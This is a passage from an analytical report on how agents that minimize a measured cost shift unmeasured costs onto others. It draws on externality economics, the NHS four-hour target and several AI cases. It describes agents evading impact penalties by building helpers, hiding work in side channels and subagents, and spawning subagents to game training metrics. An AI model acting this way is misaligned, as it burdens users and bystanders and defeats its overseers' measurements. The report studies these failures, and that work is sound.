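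Energy and token totals can't include the time people spend reviewing an agent's work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of finished work includes retries, checking and the person who signs it off, and that this price probably falls much more slowly. Suppose a task costs $3.26 on GPT-6 Astra, the average that Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026, and $0.49 on a model that costs 15% as much. If reviewing each result takes $5 of a person's time, the total falls from $8.26 to $5.49, or by 34% instead of 85%. If the cheaper model's results needed another $3 of review, they would cost more in total than Astra's.

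Whoever measures resource use may have a stake in the result, as a company does when it measures its own data centers. Agents may also deliberately exploit resources that aren't counted.

| Cost | Unit | Ease of metering | Who controls the meter | Usually left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds or minutes | Easy | Whoever runs the task | Machines and people working in parallel |
| Computation | Tokens or operations | Easy for tokens, harder for operations | The model's provider | Tools, data movement, work on other machines |
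| Energy | Joules | Easy on a robot; hard for outsiders to check in a data center | The owner of the hardware | Idle machines, cooling, training, human effort |
| Resources in general | Money, machine-hours or staff hours | Easy for anything with an invoice | Sellers, who set prices, and employers, who record hours | Reserved equipment, access rights, unpaid time |
| Departure from a default | Nats | Easy if both policies give probabilities; hard for effects on the world | The developer, who also chooses the default | Harm that the default already does |

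## Why does minimizing a measured cost raise unmeasured ones?

A small model helps explain why the hospital robot hands its sample to the porter when energy is the measured cost. Suppose a task needs 10 units of work. The agent can do the work itself, which adds 1 to its measured cost per unit, or get other people to do it, which adds nothing. Each unit those people do adds k to their own cost, on the same scale.

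An agent that minimizes measured cost gives all 10 units to other people, whatever k is. Its measured cost falls from 10 to 0, while the true cost, which includes everyone's losses, goes from 10 to 10k.

| Cost to others per unit, k | Measured cost | True cost | Compared with the agent doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 lower |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | The same |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 20 higher |

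Cost shifting means lowering the measured cost by raising an unmeasured one. It increases the total only if other people lose more than the agent saves. The porter plan saved the robot 13 kilojoules, worth about a twentieth of a cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but took 8 minutes of staff time, worth $2.67 at $20 an hour. But having a nurse hold a door for five seconds is probably worthwhile if it spares the robot a ten-minute detour.

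The agent has no reason to distinguish these cases. It would still hand over all 10 units even if each one added 0.99 to its measured cost instead of nothing. At k = 3, it would then save 0.1 while other people would lose 30.

A shift that lowers the total can still be unfair. At k = 0.5, the agent's owner gains 10 and other people lose 5 without agreeing to it. The owner could pay them 5 and still gain 5, but nothing in the agent's score leads to that payment. The losses may also fall on the same few porters every day.

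Minimizing a measured cost raises unmeasured ones when the agent can substitute one for the other. Suppose an agent has 100 plans that each cost 10 in total, and the measured part is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A plan picked at random has an average unmeasured cost of 5, but the plan with the lowest measured cost has an unmeasured cost of 10, because any reduction in one cost adds the same amount to the other. If the two costs varied independently, the chosen plan's unmeasured cost would be about average. If they rose together, as energy use and motor wear often do in a walking robot, minimizing one would reduce the other.

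### Charging for the harm

Economists call losses like the porter's externalities, a term that also covers benefits to people outside the decision. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. The two differ when a landowner's game rabbits overrun a neighbor's land, or when factory smoke dirties a town's laundry and damages its buildings. Pigou called such harms "uncharged disservices". A lamp at a private door that also lights the street provides an uncharged service.

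Pigou argued that a better contract between buyer and seller won't fix this, because the people affected aren't parties to the contract. The state can instead tax activities that harm others and subsidize those that help them. One of his examples is the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motorists wore out.

Later economists turned this into a rule that the charge should equal the harm. In the two-source model, the agent would be charged k for each unit it hands over. At k = 3, handing over the work would cost it 30, so it does the work itself. At k = 0.5, handing over the work would cost it only 5, so it still hands it over. Both choices are right. The charge is attractive because the designer only has to know the harm, and can leave the agent to compare the charge with its own costs and options.

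The charge has to follow the harm closely, though. Suppose one favor is a minor nuisance to the porter but ten ruin the day, so that x units of work cost other people 0.1x² in total. The true cost is then

> (10 − x) + 0.1x²

This is lowest at x = 5, where it is 7.5, compared with 10 if either side did all the work. An agent charged the full 0.1x² hands over 5 units. A flat charge per unit can't reliably produce this split, because the agent hands over everything if the charge is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1. Charging for half the harm, 0.05x², doesn't help, because the agent still hands over all 10 units and incurs a charge of 5.

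Pigou also warned against counting every loss as a social cost. When a firm introduces better machines, the owners of older machines lose income as prices fall, but buyers gain as much as those owners lose. By the same reasoning, a designer who counts a courier's lost income as a cost of using a delivery robot should also count the customers' savings as a benefit.

### Bargaining over the harm

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that restraining A from harming B harms A, so economists were wrong to ask how to restrain A. He concluded that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

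In Coase's best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher must pay for damage, adding the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that $3 by adding the third steer. In both cases, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs.

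By the same reasoning, the law in the two-source model affects who pays whom but not who does the work. At k = 3, if other people have the right to refuse the work, they will want at least 30 to do it, and the agent's owner would rather pay 10 to have the agent do it. If they have no such right, they would pay up to 30 to be left alone, and the owner should accept anything above 10. The agent therefore does the work whether or not people have the right to refuse. At k = 0.5, other people do it under either rule.

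Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a charge would miss. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and cattle destroy $3 worth of it. Both sides gain if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the land uncultivated. Likewise, suppose the porters could avoid the harm of 30 by rearranging their rounds, at a cost of 4. The lowest-cost solution is for them to do this and take on the robot's work. But a charge of 3 per unit, based on the harm before anyone adjusts, would lead the robot to do the work itself at a cost of 10.

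This all depends on low bargaining costs. Medema (2020) states the result, known as the Coase theorem: if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever starts with the rights. The outcome is the same whoever starts with the rights only if people's preferences also take a special form and wealth doesn't limit how much they can offer. A poor patient might accept no less than $100 to give up a quiet night, yet be unable to pay $100 for one. That patient sleeps only if patients start with the right to quiet.

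Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Suppose the harm of 30 is spread over 300 patients, who lose 0.1 each. A bargain would save 20 in total, so it isn't worth making if including each patient costs more than about 0.07. When no bargain is made, the initial rights affect the outcome. Coase thought regulation might work better when many people are affected. But he also thought that economists tended to overestimate its benefits and that doing nothing would often be cheapest.

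He also pointed out that a single firm can replace bargaining with a management decision. The hospital both runs the robot and employs the porter, so it can decide whose time to use. It doesn't have that authority over a visitor the robot asks for help.

In Coase's argument, a rancher who turns down $3 has lost $3. But if an agent minimizes a metered cost that includes only what it spends, an offer of 20 to leave the porters alone makes no difference to its score, and it turns the offer down. The designer could credit such payments to the agent, but the agent could then profit by threatening to cause harm. Coase acknowledged that a rancher might enlarge the herd to get a bigger payment, though he argued that such maneuvers don't affect the long-run result.

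### Cost shifting as normal business

In *Social Costs in Economic Development*, the economist K. William Kapp defines social costs as harmful effects of production that businesses leave out of their accounts and that other people, or the economy as a whole, tend to bear. Since a business doesn't have to answer for these harms, they don't affect how much it produces.

On this view, we should expect cost shifting from any business that decides by its accounts, and a clean balance sheet is no evidence against it. Competition strengthens the argument. If one firm does its own work at a cost of 10 and its rival pushes the work onto others, the rival can charge less and take the first firm's customers. Training can have a similar effect on agents, because it reinforces policies with a low measured cost regardless of who bears the unmeasured costs.

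Kapp's view suggests that dealing with harms one at a time may fail. Suppose the agent can also ask patients' relatives for help, and each unit of help costs the relatives 5 and adds 0.1 to the agent's measured cost. At first the agent relies on the porters, at a true cost of 30. If the designer charges it 3 per unit for the porters' time, it turns to the relatives, and the true cost rises to 51. The charge for the porters' time is accurate, but the total rises because the agent still isn't charged for the harm to the relatives.

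How often this happens depends on what other ways the agent has to save. A robot that finds a shorter, empty corridor lowers its own cost without shifting any of it onto others. Kapp's definition also refers to "given conditions and institutional arrangements", so a change in the law can add a harm to the accounts of whoever causes it, as the petrol duty did for some of the damage to roads.

### Strong rewards and neglected work

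Employers face a related problem when they can measure only some of a worker's duties. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills reasonably well but may not measure curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores can make teachers work harder, but it can also draw their effort away from the parts of teaching that tests don't measure.

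In their model, a worker receives a fixed wage plus a reward α for each unit of measured performance, and chooses how much effort to put into each task. More effort in total becomes increasingly unpleasant. If noise in the measurement is no concern, the best reward is

> α = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit added to the measured task. One more unit of measured effort therefore gives the employer a net gain of B₁ − d × B₂. A worker who chooses freely will add measured effort until the cost to them of one more unit equals the reward, α, so the reward is right when α = B₁ − d × B₂.

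Suppose B₁ is 10 and d is 0.5. If B₂ is 8, the best reward is 6. If B₂ is 20, the best reward is zero, and if B₂ is higher still, the employer should penalize measured performance. But if a unit of measured effort adds half a unit of unmeasured effort, d is −0.5 and the best reward at B₂ = 8 rises to 14. When measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the full formula divides the reward by a number greater than 1.

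Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In their example, a building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. They assume that the contractor will willingly do some work without a bonus, that how tiring the job is depends only on total attention, and that a job done with no care is worthless.

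With no bonus, the contractor willingly puts in some effort and doesn't mind how it is divided between care and speed. The contractor therefore follows the homeowner's wishes, and the job has some value. With any bonus for speed, shifting attention from care to speed raises the contractor's pay without requiring more effort, so all the attention goes to speed and the job is worthless. With a penalty for speed, the contractor ignores the schedule and does less work overall. The homeowner therefore does best by offering neither a bonus nor a penalty.

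Strong rewards for one duty work better when the worker's other duties are easy to measure, or when the worker bears the consequences of neglecting them. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that owners of fast-food franchises kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profits. Unlike a manager, a franchise owner who lets the restaurant deteriorate loses part of its value.

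The case for a fixed wage relies on the worker's goodwill. An agent that only minimizes a measured cost has none, so if the designer removes that cost from its score, it may meet the success target in any way, including a wasteful or harmful one. Keeping the agent close to a default policy could partly replace goodwill. Such an agent is also indifferent to risk, because it minimizes an average.

With a success floor, the agent has no reason to neglect other things for the sake of success beyond p. But every unit of measured cost it saves still improves its score, and in the two-source model this incentive pushes work onto other people. The designer could weaken the incentive by giving no credit for reducing the cost below, say, 6. The agent would then have to hand over only four units instead of ten, and would be indifferent to handing over more.

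### Optimizing an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a robot's score leaves out some of the things people value. They represent the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, and the score includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot eventually raises its score as high as it can.

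In their example, a company recommends content to users and cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The robot is scored only on revenue and engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each. The robot then raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally.

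| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first because the company had too little of what the score includes. After the second row, each further gain in the score does more harm than good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. In the two-source model, a simple case, the porters' free time falls until the agent has no more work to give them.

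Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push well-being below any given level, however low. First, for every level, the possible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Second, a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

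The set of states at least as good as the chosen level is closed and bounded, so some state in it gives the robot its highest score within the set. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by slightly reducing an attribute the score omits. Its highest possible score therefore lies outside the set, and a robot that keeps approaching that score must leave the set. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, a robot could push some incomplete score to its limit while well-being keeps returning to an acceptable level.

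The proof doesn't establish how quickly things get worse, and the robot may do a lot of good first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep the gains by regularly updating the score to cover whatever they currently value most per unit of resources. This requires the robot to waste nothing and to change the world slowly enough for people to respond. In the example, the company would stop the robot or change its score when all four amounts reached 5. Holding the missing attributes constant would also prevent the decline, but the designer would need a way to protect things that nobody has listed.

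Unlike the robot as described so far, an agent that stops at a success floor does not push its score to the limit. If the company required revenue and engagement to total 10 and the robot stopped there, the true value would be 20. With a floor of 12 it would be 19.5, and only a floor above 14 would leave the company worse off than at the start. A moderate floor therefore prevents much of the harm from pursuing success too far, provided that the robot makes the same even trade-offs on the way to the floor.

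The agent will sacrifice something unmeasured whenever doing so lowers its measured cost and still meets the floor. The resulting harm usually can't grow without limit, because most measured costs can't fall below zero. In the two-source model, the agent has only 10 units of work to shift, so the harm is at most 10k, though that can still be large. If the measured cost can go negative, this limit disappears. For example, a robot that gets credit for electricity it returns to the building may keep gaining by taking charged batteries from other people's equipment long after it has delivered the sample.

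## How can AI agents shift costs onto others, and have they?

The agent in the two-source model could shift work only by giving it to other people. Real agents can also shift costs onto their surroundings, other programs, or equipment that their meters don't cover, or leave them for someone to deal with later. The figures in the next few paragraphs are illustrative.

### Where the cost can go

A cleaning robot scored on battery use can save energy by pushing dirt into the corridor instead of collecting it, which leaves the rest of the work to whoever cleans the corridor. Bystanders can also face more risk or longer waits, as when cars were held up on the ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation.

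An agent can shift costs onto people by leaving them to answer its questions, check its work and fix its mistakes. Suppose a coding agent needs to know which database a company uses. It can read 20,000 tokens of files, which costs 10 cents at $5 per million tokens, or it can ask the user. Asking adds almost nothing to the token count, but answering takes the user two minutes, worth $1 at $30 an hour. Asking is still better if the files are out of date and a wrong guess would ruin an afternoon's work, so the number of questions is a poor measure of cost shifting.

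An agent can also pass work to a subagent, which is a second agent that it starts and directs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes subagents that run a program's tests and report only the failures. Suppose the tests print 50,000 tokens and the report is 300 tokens long. A meter on the main agent would count the report but not the test output the subagent read, which the account holder also pays for. Using the subagent may still lower the total, because if the main agent had read the full output and then taken 20 more steps, it would have processed those 50,000 tokens again at each step, or a million tokens in all.

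Side channels are resources that an agent can use without its meter recording them. An agent with a token budget might write a 200-token script that runs for 40 hours on the company's build server, trying every possible setting. The meter records only the 200 tokens, while the company pays for the electricity and other programmers wait for the server. An agent can also keep work off its meter by using a colleague's account or by doing the work in advance. A robot scored on the time each delivery takes could plan 1,000 routes overnight and use ten of them, and the only planning time in its score would be the moment it takes to look up a route.

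Finally, an agent can leave work for others to do later. Suppose the same faulty calculation appears in five places in a program, and one of them causes a test to fail. Fixing that one takes 2,000 tokens, and fixing all five takes 10,000. An agent that minimizes tokens fixes only that one. The test passes, but whoever runs into the next fault has to find the cause again.

### Helpers that a penalty doesn't bind

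A designer could try to prevent all this by penalizing the agent for its effects on the world, but Stuart Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains how an agent could escape such a penalty by building a helper. The post mainly concerns attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve various other goals if it tried. An agent that suddenly becomes able to achieve many more goals has probably gained power.

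In Armstrong's example, an agent moves around a grid and earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty compares how soon the agent could get a robot onto a red button, if that were its only aim, with how soon it could have done so had it never acted. The agent starts eight squares from the red button. If each turn of delay reduces the value of pressing that button by a tenth, the agent's ability to press it starts at 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button runs beside the red one, where the ability would be 0.9, so an agent under a heavy penalty for gaining ability takes a long detour.

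But the agent can build a second robot from parts lying nearby and send it along the short route. The agent itself stays eight squares from the red button, so its measured ability is still 0.43 and it receives no penalty.

This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would apply. The second robot also can't press the red button on its way, because the agent's prospects of a red-button reward would rise as the robot approached. The penalty therefore no longer prevents the agent from being able to do something, only from doing it, which is a weaker restriction.

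Another version of the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn. The agent can use the helper to avoid this penalty completely. It programs the helper to wait for two turns and then do whatever best serves the agent's goal. Building the helper never changes how quickly the agent could reach the red button. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty because doing nothing is the standard of comparison.

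Armstrong traces the problem to a more general cause than helpers, which is that an agent can evade a penalty on what it could do in the future by restricting its own future actions. If the agent in the example makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without incurring the penalty, because it could not step onto the button at any point on the way.

Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade, at least when the agent is compared with how it would be if it had never acted. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent robot, it can no longer reach the red button, and the penalty applies. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the robot under its command, but then the robot's abilities count as its own. A helper therefore lets an agent gain more power than the penalty is meant to allow, but doesn't let it become weaker without being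 penalized.

An ordinary cost meter is easier to evade than these penalties. In the grid, the agent had to give up control of its helper to evade the penalty, but an agent charged only for its own electricity or tokens can direct a helper's every move without the helper's work counting toward its cost.

### Replies to the subagent problem

A designer could apply the penalty to helpers too, but would then have to define a helper. Armstrong compares a simple robot that always goes straight with a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither can turn toward the button, the robot because of its program and the boulder because of its momentum, so it is hard to say why the robot's "abilities" should count and the boulder's shouldn't. Penalizing resource use avoids part of this difficulty, because a designer can count a machine's electricity without deciding whether the machine is an agent.

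A commenter on the post compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and people have developed elaborate rules for such cases. The commenter expected a robust penalty to need similar detail about the agent's surroundings. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction.

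Dropping the comparison with doing nothing would close one loophole but create a worse incentive. As the first commenter noted, the agent would then gain by preventing people from becoming too good at the measured goal, because the penalty applies to people and helpers alike.

Another suggested fix is to measure the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal. A helper that kept this ability low would also hold back the agent's progress, so the agent would have less reason to build one. But if doing nothing still carries no penalty, the agent can build the helper and then stop acting.

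Armstrong designed the helpers by hand, so his examples show that a way around the penalty exists, but not that a trained agent would find it. He argues that a capable agent should be able to do what a person can, especially since the helper only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. This is plausible for an agent that plans far ahead, but less so for one that learns by trial and error, which would have to build a working helper by chance before training could reinforce the behavior.

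### Agents trained to cut a cost

There is little direct evidence that agents learn to shift costs onto others. The closest case is probably the length-penalized model that left out code a user would have to restore, and it did so on only two tasks.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether agents learn to pass work to subagents or users because their budget doesn't count that work. Such a test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same success target. One copy's budget would count only its own tokens, while the other's would also count its subagents' tokens and its users' time. The difference in how much work the two copies passed on would measure the effect of leaving subagents and users out of the budget.

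The training of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes close to the first half of this test. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which a coordinator splits a task among subagents that work at the same time. According to Kimi's website, it can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. Prompting Guide, a website about using language models, explains that the training counts steps on the critical path against the coordinator instead of total steps. If 100 subagents work at the same time and each takes 15 steps, only 15 of the 1,500 steps count against the coordinator.

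With this measure, another subagent adds nothing to the total unless it takes longer than the rest. Yet a common failure in training was "serial collapse", in which the coordinator did everything itself. Moonshot had to reward parallel work to prevent this. That reward led to the opposite problem, "spurious parallelism", which the blog post *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* describes as creating subagents to game the metrics without usefully dividing the task. A separate reward for finished subtasks discouraged it.

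So a free helper was not enough to make the coordinator delegate, and a reward for delegating explains the pointless delegation better than an incentive to save steps does. Moonshot reports that the swarm finishes suitable tasks 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, but the speedup doesn't measure how much total work the swarm did.

*Parason* contains a similar incentive. Besides penalizing the length of the critical path, its reward includes a bonus based on

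> 1 − (tokens on the critical path / total tokens)

If an answer has 1,000 tokens on the critical path and 2,000 in total, its value is 0.5. Adding 2,000 useless tokens in parallel branches raises the value to 0.75 without making the answer faster. The designers cap this bonus and make correctness the main objective, which limits how much an agent could gain from padding.

### When time and money fall together

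*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) comes closest to the constrained problem. It trains a coordinator to minimize a weighted sum of elapsed time and money while keeping average accuracy at least as high as the same coordinator reaches without a time penalty. The system can also stop early, because after each model call a small network predicts whether the remaining calls are worth waiting for.

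The table compares the full method with two simpler versions on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge. The version with a plain time penalty has no accuracy floor and can't stop early.

| Test and training | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Cost per question (hundredths of a cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no time penalty | 95.7% | 35.6 | 17.4 |
| HumanEval, plain time penalty | 93.1% | 31.8 | 18.1 |
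| HumanEval, full method | 95.4% | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, no time penalty | 66.3% | 22.5 | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, plain time penalty | 60.9% | 20.9 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, full method | 66.3% | 14.8 | 10.9 |

The full method took less time and spent less money, even though time counted for more than 20 times as much as money in its score on these tests. This is probably because skipping an unnecessary call saves both.

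The plain penalty did worse. It saved 7% to 11% of the time on these two tests but led to more mistakes, which would have fallen on the people relying on the answers. Its money cost rose by 4% to 5%, which may be chance. Shi and colleagues didn't measure users' time, so their results can't rule out that either version shifted costs onto users.

Several other training methods from 2026 include helpers' work in the coordinator's cost. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the coordinator and counts the cost of carrying out the whole task. *COLLATOR* (2026) counts the text that helpers read as well as the text they write, and gives larger helper models a higher weight, so the coordinator can't lower its cost by handing everything to the largest one. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) counts the total length of the record and the cost of the tools. These measures make it harder to hide work in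 a subagent, but none of them counts a person's time.

### Agents that only pursued a task

An agent can impose costs on others even when it has no incentive to reduce its own. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, but nobody has shown that minimizing a cost caused those actions.

Extra subagents often bring little benefit even to the agent using them. In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and gained at least as much speed. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most speed with a moderate number. The additional subagents save no time for whoever pays for them, so using them looks more like poor planning than cost shifting.

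*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In its system, ParaGUI, a planner directs up to five workers that operate ordinary computer programs. ParaGUI succeeded on 46.4% of 233 tasks, against 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, and used about half as many steps on the critical path and fewer than half as many tokens. But its workers run on a different model, Seed-1.8. When ParaGUI and Seed-1.8 working alone had the same outcome, ParaGUI used more tokens and did not consistently save steps. The comparison with Claude therefore reflects the choice of model as well as the division of work.

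Outsiders can't tell whether the agents in widely used products learned to delegate through training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that public documents about OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how they use several agents but not whether the companies train them to coordinate. Among the works it reviewed up to May 2026, the survey also found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for teaching a group of agents when to stop.

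### People who use AI

The best-documented burdens on outsiders come from people's decisions to use AI. On arXiv, researchers post papers before journals review them, and volunteer moderators check each submission. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

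If a moderator spends five minutes on each submission, the monthly work has grown from about 1,700 hours to 3,400 in two years. The time an author saves by using AI to write a paper in a day instead of a month doesn't account for the moderator's five minutes.

arXiv permits authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, and some of the added papers report good work that AI made faster. But arXiv also describes a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in authors splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. As a result, other authors wait days or weeks longer.

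On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. Gault lists several earlier, narrower measures, including a requirement that new authors get an endorsement from an existing author and one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

The limit moves some of the burden back to authors, but it applies equally to careless authors and productive ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteers have. A researcher whose AI tools produce three sound results in a month must now hold one back. Rejected papers also count toward the limit.

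SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Philip Cohen (2026). The pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors to find other outlets, so it may have passed some of the work to moderators elsewhere.

Volunteers who maintain free software face the same imbalance. A program can write a convincing bug report in a minute, while a maintainer may need an hour to establish that the bug doesn't exist. The maintainer loses that hour even if neither the program nor its user is minimizing anything, but an agent scored on bugs reported per token would have a reason to send many more such reports.

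## What happened when organizations were told to cut a measured cost?

Organizations have worked under numerical targets for much longer than AI agents have, so researchers have had time to find out who bore the costs that the targets didn't measure. One of the most closely studied cases is the four-hour target for accident and emergency (A&E) departments in English public hospitals.

### The four-hour target

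From 2004, A&E departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. The target is a minimum success rate, and success includes meeting a time limit, as it did for the employee who had to get to work within 40 minutes.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of $300 for every late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average A&E visit. A department that saw 1,000 patients in a week and kept 51 of them too long would owe $15,300, but if it kept only 50 too long, it would owe nothing. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were also likely to lose their jobs.

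Reported waits in A&E fell quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites auditors' figures showing that the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming in.

Bevan and Hood also collected reports of how some hospitals managed this. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This made those patients wait longer and may have delayed help for others who needed the ambulances. Some hospitals cancelled operations or brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. Under a separate rule, emergency patients had to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

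Patients reported longer waits than hospitals recorded. According to official figures, 96% of patients left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember their waits, but their memories would have to be badly biased to explain the 19-point gap.

Nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures, so Bevan and Hood had to rely on occasional inquiries, surveys and anecdotes. These show that gaming happened but not how common it was. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for signs of gaming and of neglected unmeasured work in data from all 155 hospital trusts, which run England's public hospitals. They found that waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence that hospitals had neglected unmeasured work or made their performance look better than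 it was.

Both accounts can be right if the worst practices were real but too rare to affect the overall results. Three years later, Bevan himself argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that they had not, and that they had brought real improvements in care.

### Did the deadline harm patients?

An unusually large number of patients left A&E just before the four-hour limit. Staff could have produced this spike in three ways, of which only the last could have helped patients: falsifying the times, holding back patients who were ready to leave sooner, or hurrying patients who would otherwise have stayed longer.

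Gruber and colleagues studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. No systematic records of waiting times exist from before the four-hour target, so they estimated what waits would have been without it. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits under 180 minutes or over 400, and used it to fill in the range between. By this estimate, the target shortened waits in that range by 21 minutes on average. Waits fell by 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but left before then.

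Falsification seems to explain little of the spike. If staff record times honestly, the last digits of the waits in minutes should be evenly spread, and fewer than 1% of the records looked wrong on this test. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the annual target by less than two percentage points. If these hospitals could freely alter their records, they would probably have altered a few more to avoid the fines.

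The deadline led A&E doctors to order about 5% more tests and raised the share of patients they admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions didn't significantly increase procedures or days spent in hospital, so doctors probably made many of them only to end the measured wait. The government still had to pay hospitals for these admissions, which raised the total cost per patient by about 5%.

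Yet mortality in the 30 days after a visit was 14% lower among affected patients than Gruber and colleagues estimate it would have been without the deadline. After a year the difference had narrowed to 3%. The deadline shortened waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and their mortality also fell the most, although their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but mortality fell by about the same amount. Both patterns suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life saved cost about $43,000.

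These results depend on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried were similar to those who still stayed past four hours. Checks on patients' age and predicted risk of death support this assumption. But the study can't show what happened to patients waiting in ambulances, because it, like the target, measured time only from when they entered the department. Earlier British research had found only weak and inconsistent evidence that the target reduced deaths. The deadline probably did more good than harm in the years that Gruber and colleagues studied, though it shifted some burdens onto others.

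### When the meter stopped too soon

Other health targets of the same period are harder to defend. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. After the government began rating services on this target, even the worst reached nearly 70%. But Bevan and Hood cite an inquiry which found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where more people live within eight minutes of an ambulance. This would have made rural patients wait longer.

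One hospital's eye clinic had a target for how long new patients waited. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which needed the same doctors but had no target. Incident reports show that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount.

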